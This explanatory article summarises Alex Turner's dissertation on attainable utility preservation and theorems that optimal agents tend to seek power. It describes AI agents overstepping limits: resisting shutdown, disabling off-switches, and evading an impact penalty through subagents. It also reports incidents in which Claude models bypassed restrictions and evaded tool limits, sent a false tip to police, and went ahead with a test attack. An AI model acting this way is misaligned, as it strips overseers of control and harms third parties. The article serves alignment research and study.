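# Alex Turner's dissertation "On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence"

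## What is the dissertation about, and what did it set out to show?

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* is Alex Turner's doctoral dissertation, completed at Oregon State University in May 2022 under the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave in line with human interests. Turner starts from the premise that nobody knows how to do this for a very intelligent agent. He asks whether, without a full solution, people could at least build capable agents that have a limited impact on the world and do not seek power of their own accord.

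To limit an agent's impact, Turner proposes a training method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals while it does its task. He tests the method in small simulated worlds. He has no comparable method for power-seeking, but he proves theorems about when gaining or keeping power is the best move for most of the goals an agent might have.

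Turner had worked on impact since 2018 and on power since 2019. According to his profile, he is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

### A robot, a room and a vase

Most of the dissertation relies on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which a toy example is enough to explain. A robot stands at the door of a square room, five tiles by five. The door is in the middle of one wall, and the robot's task is to reach the tile directly opposite. A vase on the centre tile blocks the direct path.

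A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, in this case the robot's tile and the condition of the vase. There are 49 states, 25 with a broken vase and 24 with a whole one, because the robot cannot enter the vase's tile without breaking it. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. It can move one tile in any of four directions or do nothing, which is called the *no-op*. The MDP also contains the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Every move succeeds on a dry floor, but on a wet floor a move might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise send the robot sideways. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

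A *reward function* gives a number to each state. Suppose the designers write the obvious one, which gives 1 for each time step the robot spends on the far tile and 0 for every other step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

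With γ = 0.9, the straight route takes four moves, after which the robot collects 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of $0.9^4 + 0.9^5 + \dots \approx 6.56$. The route around the vase takes six moves and earns about 5.31. No other policy beats the straight route, so going through the vase is *optimal* for this reward function. The shorter route earns more for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so a more patient robot would also go through the vase.

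The figure 6.56 is the robot's *attainable utility* at the door, which is the most reward any policy could earn from there. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this the optimal value, written $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ for reward function $R$ and state $s$.

We can compute attainable utility for any reward function, including ones the robot was not trained on. If the reward is 1 for every step in which the vase is whole, the attainable utility at the door is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and it drops to 0 for good once the vase breaks. If the reward is instead 1 for every step spent at the door, the attainable utility from the far tile is 6.56 whether or not the vase is broken, because the robot can get back in four moves. Breaking the vase therefore reduces the robot's attainable utility for the first goal but not the second, and much of the dissertation relies on comparisons of this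 kind.

### What the reward function leaves out

The robot in the example correctly followed its written rule, but the designers had left out the vase, which they cared about. Suppose their true preferences give 1 per step for the far tile and another 1 per step for a whole vase. Under those preferences, the straight route gets about 8.46 and the detour about 15.31, so the optimal policy for the written rule is a poor one for what the designers wanted.

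Adding a term for the vase would fix this case, but it would not protect the rug, the wiring, the cat, or anything else the designers did not think of. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) makes the same point about a widget-making agent. Rewarding the agent for the widget may be easy, but penalizing its many possible side effects is hard.

Misspecified rewards have produced odd behaviour in simple systems. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) recounts two examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red brick's height, and it learned to stand the brick on end. Both agents scored well without doing the job. The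 robot in the vase example fails differently. It does the job it was given but damages something that isn't part of the job, which is what Turner means by a side effect.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, define a negative side effect as one that reduces the potential value for the true reward function. In the room, a robot that has reached the far tile with the vase whole can still earn 20 under the designers' true reward function. If the vase is broken, it can earn only 10, so the side effect has a size of 10.

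Under this definition, a physical change is a side effect only if something achievable is lost. A robot could rearrange every speck of dust in the room without causing a side effect, if nobody's goals depended on the dust. Turner had worked out this view in *Reframing Impact*, an illustrated series of essays that he names in the dissertation as its philosophical background. The series includes an essay titled "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact".

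Computing a side effect under this definition requires the true reward function, and if the designers could write that down, they would not have the problem. Turner's AUP gets around this by using other goals, often randomly generated, as stand-ins. In a 2021 interview with the researcher Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner described the hope that an agent that stays able to do many different things may also, in a sense by accident, stay able to do the right thing, even though nobody has told it what that is.

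### Instrumental convergence

The second half of the dissertation concerns agents that have more freedom to act, and so can do more harm, than a robot in an empty room. Turner introduces the worry with a thought experiment from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a hard problem in mathematics. More computing hardware would help with the proof, and the Earth contains a lot of material for building it. So the machine might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing resources, even without malice or any interest in people. As in the vase example, the reward function leaves out something people value, but here it leaves out everything they value except the proof.

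Two writers turned this sort of story into a general hypothesis. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of many different designs would show the same basic "drives", such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals from being altered, unless their builders took care to counteract them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard statement, under the name *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some means are useful for nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Turner's series of blog posts, *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that this is alarming because these actions seem to involve taking power away from humans.

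Suppose someone can permanently switch off the robot in the room when it is at the door. There are 25 goals of the form "be on this tile", one for each tile, and a robot that is off at the door can satisfy only one of them. Staying on is therefore a good means to almost all of these goals. But a robot loses nothing by being switched off there if its goal is to be at the door or to keep the vase whole. Instrumental convergence is a claim about *most* goals, and Turner wanted to define "most" precisely and find which features of an environment make the claim true.

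Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that a forecast of catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

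Turner's theorems about optimal policies largely assume that an agent will pursue what is useful for its goal. An optimal policy maximizes a single reward function, so the agent uses whatever means are part of the best plan. How closely any trained system resembles such a policy is a separate question, about which Turner later came to have serious doubts.

### Five chapters from five papers

Each of the five research chapters is based on a paper. The earliest is *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which Turner wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. It introduces AUP and tests it in gridworlds, tiny environments much like the room with the vase. The second chapter is based on the paper Turner wrote with Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, which appeared at NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It tests AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger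 and more chaotic worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules.

By then Turner had a method but no exact statement of the problem it was supposed to solve. He gives one in the third chapter, from the paper with Aseem Saxena and Tadepalli, by treating side effects as a game between a person and an AI assistant. Only the person knows the true goal at first, and the problem is how the assistant should act until the person reveals it.

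The fourth chapter, on power, is based on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner published at NeurIPS 2021 with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli. The paper defines power formally and proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The fifth chapter drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli published that work at NeurIPS 2022, some months after the dissertation, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

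The dissertation covers a training penalty, AUP, and a body of pure theory. Both measure how pursuing one goal changes an agent's ability to pursue others, and the theory grew out of a puzzle about the method. AUP protected things its designers cared about even though the goals in its penalty were random, and it was unclear why an agent's ability to achieve random goals should have anything to do with whether it breaks a vase. When Filan asked about this on AXRP, Turner said that in 2019 he had only intuitions. Abilities tend to rise and fall together, since a dead agent can do nothing and a faster one can do most things better. He said he wrote the paper on optimal policies to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so. The concluding chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also describes the MDP theory as an attempt to explain AUP.

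The game in the third chapter shows how close the two subjects are. Turner and colleagues prove that while the assistant waits to learn the true goal, its best course is to trade off the reward it expects now against its POWER, the fourth chapter's measure of an agent's average ability to achieve many goals. Here power is desirable, because an assistant that keeps its options open can still do the right thing once it learns what that is. But in the same paper they warn that an agent which shares its environment with people may gain POWER by preventing them from correcting it, and the same ability to achieve many goals could help it do so.

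### The stakes as Turner saw them

Turner explained on AXRP that he had two hopes for research on side effects. The modest one was that a robot in a place full of breakable things could do its task without breaking them, and without needing a list of what not to break. The ambitious one concerned artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Even if people could not write down a goal that was safe for such a system to maximize, perhaps they could still get something fairly good from it while keeping its effect on the world small.

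Turner had lost much of his enthusiasm for the ambitious hope by 2021, a year before he finished the dissertation. Even if limiting impact worked perfectly and every powerful AI had a setting for how much impact to allow, competing companies would each have a reason to raise it a little further, and only one would need to go too far.

Turner's greatest fear was that people would lose control to such systems. In *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he calls human disempowerment a key part of how AI might go very badly wrong. The theorems compare what different reward functions make optimal inside a model, so they don't show how likely disempowerment is in the real world or when it might happen. Turner acknowledges in the introduction that the dissertation offers no reliable way to prevent an AI from seeking power.

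## Can an agent avoid damage without a list of what to avoid?

AUP leaves the task reward as the designers wrote it and subtracts a penalty. To compute the penalty, the designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that the agent doesn't have to pursue. For each one the agent estimates a *Q-value*, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, which is the most reward it could earn under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best for that goal. In other words, a Q-value is attainable utility with the first move fixed. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner defines the AUP reward as

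$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator cancels out the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

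Suppose the robot from the vase example has taken one step into the room and now faces the vase, with γ = 0.9. It has two auxiliary goals, one that gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is whole and one that gives 1 for each step the robot is at the door. If the robot does nothing, it can still get 10 for the first goal and 8.1 for the second. Stepping into the vase cuts these to 1 and 7.29, a total change of 9.81. Dividing by 18.1, the total for doing nothing, gives a penalty of 0.54λ. Stepping sideways only takes the robot a little further from the door, so its penalty is 0.04λ. Over the whole trip, the detour is the better route when λ exceeds about 2.5.

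One of these goals mentions the vase, but the auxiliary goals don't have to. In his gridworld experiments, Turner drew them at random, giving every state a number between 0 and 1. Breaking the vase puts 24 of the room's 49 states permanently out of reach, and for about half of all random goals, the best state is one of those 24. So breaking the vase tends to make even goals that have nothing to do with vases harder to achieve.

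### Why inaction, and why penalize gains?

If the penalty were instead based on how far the world had changed from its starting state, the robot would have a reason to stop a clock, because the clock's hands move whether or not the robot acts.

The designers could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, but this creates an incentive for the robot to undo its own work. Suppose the robot's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to a rubbish bin. Without the robot, the vase would be gone, so the robot is penalized at every step that the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to collect the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner's *stepwise* comparison is between acting now and doing nothing now, so it penalizes the rescue only once.

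The absolute value in the formula penalizes the robot for becoming *more* able to do things, as well as less. Turner penalizes gains to discourage the robot from resisting shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing will leave it able to achieve almost nothing, while hiding from them will leave it able to achieve a lot. Resisting shutdown is therefore a gain in ability, which a penalty on losses alone would not cover.

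Even with the absolute value, the penalty can be too small if the agent looks only one step ahead. Turner considers an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Turner puts the value of waiting at 249, because the Q-value for waiting is calculated as if the agent will do its best to stay on from the next step, which means disabling the switch then. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1. (By the rules as he states them it should be 0, since an agent that disables the switch on the second step is never shut down.) Comparing with an agent that is actually shut down gives a penalty of 250. Turner's remedy is to compare a future in which the agent takes the action and then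 does nothing for several steps with one in which it does nothing throughout.

### Five small worlds

Turner and his co-authors tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and has at most 20 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it causes the side effect, the experimenters subtract 2 from its score, but the agent doesn't observe this penalty.

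- *Options*: the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where nothing can get it out again.
- *Damage*: a person paces across the route, and the agent shouldn't bump into them.
- *Correction*: the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. It should leave the switch alone, even though it then never reaches the goal.
- *Offset*: the agent should rescue a vase from the conveyor belt and not put it back.
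- *Interference*: a pallet is moving towards a person as part of work already under way, and the agent shouldn't block it.

The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, using 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. It got the best outcome in all five. The experimenters then changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | What is different | Fails |
|---|---|---|
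| Full AUP | – | none |
| Standard | no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Model-free AUP | looks one step ahead | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | compares with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Decrease AUP | penalizes losses only | Correction |

Most of the failures are the ones we would expect from the reasoning above. Inaction AUP puts the vase back on the belt, and starting-state AUP takes extra steps to stop the pallet.

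A rival method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, failed Correction and Offset. Turner thinks it would pass all five gridworlds if it used his stepwise comparison and absolute value. If so, the results are better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable utility. The gridworlds also favor AUP, because Turner introduced Correction and later wrote that he had designed AUP to pass Options and Damage.

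The agent's behavior depends heavily on λ, the weight on the penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue anything, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner advises starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

The number of auxiliary goals matters less than one might expect. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled their own. In Options, "merely five sufficed", although Turner writes in the next chapter that the toy environments had required many.

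### SafeLife

SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent can disturb a pattern of cells just by walking up to it. It earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas in the "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns. The side-effect score measures how much those patterns differ from how they would have ended up without the agent.

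Random goals over so many states would take far too long to learn. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the experimenters trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty applied.

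The main comparison was with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | above PPO's |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| append-still | 63% | below PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |

The append-spawn result is the most impressive, because that task includes sources that create new yellow cells at random, so the world keeps changing by itself. A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its initial state, usually earned no reward there. In prune-still-easy and append-still, where the agent causes nearly every change, the cruder method caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward.

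The experimenters tested the agents on the levels the agents were trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even AUP's worst setting beat PPO at every number tested. The penalty affects only the behavior the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still cause expensive damage during training.

Turner couldn't explain why a single auxiliary goal worked so well, or why using more than two worked poorly even though adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. If AUP works because a sample of goals is a proxy for the designers' own, a larger sample should be a better proxy. He guesses that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals, so measuring the change for any one of them will usually reveal the damage. That would explain why one goal is enough, but not why eight are worse.

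Turner also noticed that AUP learned some tasks faster than PPO, and suspected that the penalty helped training by steering the agent towards the task. If he is right, some of AUP's success in SafeLife has little to do with keeping options open.

### A game in which the goal arrives late

Up to this point, Turner judged by eye whether an agent was cautious. In the third chapter, he uses a score based on the game in which an assistant has to act before a person reveals the true goal. The score is the reward the assistant earns under that goal, both before and after learning what it is. Turner compares the assistant to a restaurant before the first customer has ordered, when it makes sense to prepare for many possible orders.

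Suppose the person has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the goal at each step. Until that happens, Turner and colleagues prove, the assistant should maximize

$$(1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\bar{V}^*(s)$$

with a discount rate of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar{R}$ is the reward averaged over all the goals the person might have, and $\bar{V}^*$ is the attainable utility averaged in the same way, which is closely related to POWER. Dividing by $1-p$ shows that attainable utility gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$ relative to reward, so this fraction plays the role of λ.

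In the dissertation, Turner writes that λ grows without limit as $p$ goes to 0, and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative the later the designers expect to correct the agent. This is a mistake, because the fraction goes to 0. It is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. A limit of 0 also makes more sense, because an agent that will never learn the true goal gains nothing by keeping its options open. Turner himself notes a few pages earlier that as the expected correction time goes to infinity, the agent can't do better than maximize the average reward. The separate paper by Turner and colleagues keeps the formula and leaves out the faulty passage, without mentioning an error.

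To compare AUP with the solution to this game, the dissertation rewrites the solution to include a comparison with inaction, as AUP does. But the inaction term doesn't depend on anything the assistant does, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The game also rewards the assistant for *gaining* options, whereas AUP penalizes it for that. The dissertation acknowledges that it doesn't derive AUP as a solution, and that the choice of baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

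They also used the game to evaluate AUP. In Options and Damage, they revealed the true goal at step 10 of 20 and compared an AUP agent with one trained only on the task reward, across 1,000 random goals. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the goals in Options but only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was about zero. They say they don't know why the two worlds differ. When the true goal was the intended one, to reach the target without the side effect, the AUP agent scored far higher in both worlds. When the true goal was the exact opposite, it scored only slightly lower. The Damage result casts doubt on the idea that random goals can stand in for the designers' own, because the agent avoided the side effect there but didn't score higher on most random goals.

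Turner proves that AUP's learning algorithm converges and that the penalty is small for actions the agent can easily reverse. He has no proof that preserving the agent's ability to achieve random goals will also preserve its ability to achieve the right one.

### Ways around the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on limiting the impact of AI systems, argued that an agent could escape the penalty through a subagent. AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent could build a second system to carry out the task by drastic means while keeping its own abilities about where inaction would have left them. The penalty would then be small even though the effect on the world was enormous. Turner's experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because no agent in the gridworlds or SafeLife can build another agent.

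AUP also requires a no-op, an action that does nothing, and Turner acknowledges that some environments don't have one. Even when a no-op is available, it isn't always safe. If a car on a motorway stops steering, it will crash, and a penalty for departing from that outcome would discourage the car from staying in its lane.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a partial answer to both problems in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do the task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world and have to rely on beliefs about it. The agent doesn't need a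 real no-op, an action that does nothing, because it compares its beliefs after acting with what they would be if the world had stayed as it was. Nayebi separately requires any subagents to be corrigible, and doesn't expect the impact penalty to guarantee this. For a one-step game, he proves that an agent following the best policy for these objectives always waits for the human's decision. AUP has a much smaller role in this design than in Turner's original proposal, because other objectives protect the off-switch.

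### Turner's verdicts, and AI agents in 2026

Looking back on his PhD in 2022, Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and thought he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He was still pleased that preserving a single random objective had made agents cautious in complicated worlds. He had no new objection to the method, but suspected that he had never had much hope for it and had only then admitted this to himself. In an appendix to their paper on the game, Turner and colleagues give a reason for modest expectations, which is that a formula for the motives an agent should have doesn't include a way to train those motives into an AI. They call their work "a very small contribution" to solving that problem.

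By October 2024 Turner had softened a little. AI had developed differently than he expected, because systems had learned language and human concepts early on. The old worry about a robot that breaks vases to clean a floor faster now seemed "quaint" to him. A robot running on a language model would know what people meant by a clean room, though it might still break a vase through clumsiness. He thought AUP might one day help make language-model agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but that simply asking them to check might also work.

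*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary Q-values with scores from weaker overseers and adjusting λ as the agent works. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) calls for theory that extends beyond one agent's options, the focus of AUP, to when people can still intervene in a growing group of agents.

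Recent incidents are less reassuring about simply asking an agent to avoid damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

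These are side effects in roughly Turner's sense, and some happened because an agent got around a limit instead of stopping at it. Understanding the danger doesn't seem to be enough to stop a model either. In September 2026 Anthropic described an experiment on an earlier and more serious incident. Researchers rewrote parts of the record to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model recognized that real harm had become more likely and still went ahead with the attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

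AUP probably wouldn't have prevented the false tip to the police. The penalty measures only the model's own ability to pursue other goals, and sending the tip barely reduces that ability. The penalty would be large only if one of the auxiliary goals depended on something like the accuracy of police records, and to ensure that, the designers would have to think of police records in advance.

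## Do most goals make it optimal to seek power?

AUP measures how an action changes an agent's ability to achieve a few auxiliary goals. To find out whether seeking power is optimal for most goals, Turner needed a measure that covers all the goals an agent might have. He started from a common view among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and called his formal version POWER.

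### Measuring power

Take any probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions with bounded rewards. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The expectation averages attainable utility over all the goals in the distribution. Turner subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and collects that reward whatever it does next. Future steps have a total weight of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the fraction in front divides by this weight, which gives the average reward per future step when the agent acts optimally for whichever goal it has.

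*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the formula with three states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the results are:

| State | What the agent can do from there | Average attainable utility | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | stay forever | 5 | 0.5 |
| Partial choice | stay, or visit a neighboring state and come straight back | 5.79 | 0.59 |
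| Lasting choice | stay, or move to a neighboring state and remain there | 6.5 | 0.67 |

In the dead end, the agent gets the same random reward at every step, which averages 0.5. With a lasting choice, it can stay in the better of two states, and the larger of two random rewards averages two-thirds. With a partial choice, it can visit a better neighbor only every other step, so its POWER is between the two.

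Turner also proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A patient agent's POWER therefore hardly changes as it walks around a room. Large changes come from actions that are hard to reverse. In his concluding chapter, Turner uses POWER to explain why AUP agents accept shutdown. The AUP penalty for an action is, roughly, at least as large as the difference in POWER between taking the action and doing nothing, so an agent that escapes shutdown incurs a large penalty because it gains a lot of POWER.

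An action *seeks POWER* compared with another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Whether it does depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner therefore needed a claim that holds for most distributions and most reward functions, and a definition of "most".

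### Two boxes of cards

The fifth chapter explains the definition with playing cards. Box A holds a diamond, and box B holds a heart and a spade. An agent assigns each card a value and takes the card with the highest value. Suppose the three values are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Diamond (A) | Heart (B) | Spade (B) | The agent chooses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
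| 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |

Together the six rows form an *orbit*, the set of all assignments we can get from one assignment by swapping which card has which value. Four of the six favor box B. Turner says that *most* assignments favor B if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor B as favor A. Members that favor neither box don't count. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split also qualifies. For example, if all three cards are worth 5, the orbit has only one member, which favors neither box, so the count is zero for each box and the condition holds.

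We can show without listing every row that the agent chooses from B in at least as many rows as from A. If we swap the values of the diamond and the heart in any row where the agent chooses the diamond, the heart will have the highest value, so the agent will choose from B. Different rows stay different after the swap, so each row that favors A has its own partner that favors B.

Swapping the diamond with the spade also works, and it produces partners that the first swap did not. Each of the two rows for A therefore has two partners of its own, which accounts for all four rows for B. Turner's Theorem 5.6 generalizes this to any decision procedure with adjustable settings, or *parameters*. Suppose there are $n$ permutations, each of which turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B. Suppose the new parameters are all allowed, and no two permutations ever produce the same one.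 Then every orbit has at least $n$ times as many parameters that favor B as favor A, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit favors B or is neutral.

Turner calls a procedure that meets these conditions *retargetable* from A to B. An agent that takes the diamond whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A retargetable agent doesn't have to choose well. If it always took the card with the *lowest* value, it would still choose from B in four of the six rows. The theorem depends on how many outcomes are in A and in B, and on whether changing the parameters can change which of the two the agent chooses from.

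### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and their co-authors had earlier applied the swapping argument to optimal policies, where the parameter is a reward function and the outcomes are paths through an MDP. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to the partial choice from the first table, and the right branch leads to the lasting choice. The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, but with different states, so the right branch *contains a copy* of the left.

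With γ = 0.9, a reward function that gives 1 to both states on the left and 0 elsewhere makes the left state worth 10 and the right state worth 0. Swapping each left state with its counterpart on the right reverses these values. The same swap turns every reward function that favors the left state into one that favors the right, so no orbit has more reward functions favoring the left than the right. Some reward functions favor the right state and are unchanged by the swap. For example, one that gives 1 to the neighboring state on each side and 0 elsewhere makes the right state worth 9 and the left state only 4.74, because only on the right can the agent stay in the neighboring state.

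By Proposition 4.22, a state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions of goals, at any discount rate, if its options contain a copy of the other state's options. Proposition 4.25 extends this to actions. In Thorstad's plain version, if two actions lead into regions that the agent won't otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region tends to be optimal. Under a similar condition, entering it also tends to seek POWER. If the larger region offers something extra that is the unique best choice for some reward function, entering the larger region is favored at least as often as entering the smaller one in every orbit, and more often in at least one.

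The proposition holds for impatient agents as well as patient ones, but the copy has to be exact, including the timing of every step. Turner suggests that the proposition explains why an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase immediately, but strictly, it doesn't apply to the five-by-five room. Once the robot has stepped into the vase, it can be in any of five new positions a step later, counting the tile it is on. No other first move gives it more than four new ones, because one of the possible positions is the tile where it started. So no other move gives the robot an exact copy of the options it has after breaking the vase, even though breaking it makes 24 states permanently unreachable.

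### Where a patient agent ends up

Theorem 4.29 needs much less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximize their *average* reward per step over an unlimited future. Any finite number of steps has no effect on this average, so it depends only on what the agent does in the long run, such as staying in one state or cycling through several.

The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes that matter, then most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also states the average-reward condition in its abstract.

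The condition matters because an agent's discount factor γ can determine whether it accepts shutdown. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step from now on, or walk for ten steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, shutdown is worth 5 and walking is worth about 3.5, so the agent accepts shutdown. With γ = 0.99, shutdown is worth 50 and walking is worth about 90, so the agent walks. An agent that maximizes average reward would keep walking however far away the place was.

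Corollary 4.30 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the first one, though the agent may still pass through it. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room tends not to, but it may cross the centre on its way to somewhere else.

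Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it. MDPs often represent being switched off as a *terminal state*, from which every action leads back to the same state. So if most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, they make it optimal never to enter the terminal state. The derivation doesn't assume that the agent values survival.

Turner's main example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In his scenario, the player dies immediately if they go left, but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes if they go another way. Turner keeps the rules of movement but replaces the score with arbitrary rewards for states. By the corollary, most of these reward functions make it optimal not to go left, although few of them resemble the real score.

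The result is about avoiding this particular death. In Turner's version of the game, the game-over screen shows the final position of everything in the maze, so dying later in a different position leads to a different terminal state. Many of the outcomes that make survival attractive are these later deaths. An agent that stays alive now to reach a game-over screen it prefers still counts as avoiding shutdown, so the corollary doesn't imply that the agent will try to live as long as possible.

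The ratio of outcomes also affects the strength of the result. Suppose the fork above has a third exit that leads straight to a dead end. The agent could then settle in any of four states. The original theorem guaranteed only that avoiding the dead end was optimal for at least half of each orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this guarantee to three-quarters, because there are three other states to swap with the dead end. In Pac-Man, which has far more alternatives, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

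### From shutdown to resources

Turner goes further at the end of the fourth chapter, where he considers an intelligent agent in the real world that maximizes average reward for some objective. He expects that it would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. He also reasons that an agent with $1,000,000 and two years should be able to reach many more terminal states than one with $1,000 and two months. If this pattern continues as resources increase, an agent that controls nearly everything should be able to reach the most. Because resources are finite and people want them for other purposes, he speculates that optimal decision-making in the real world tends to conflict with human interests.

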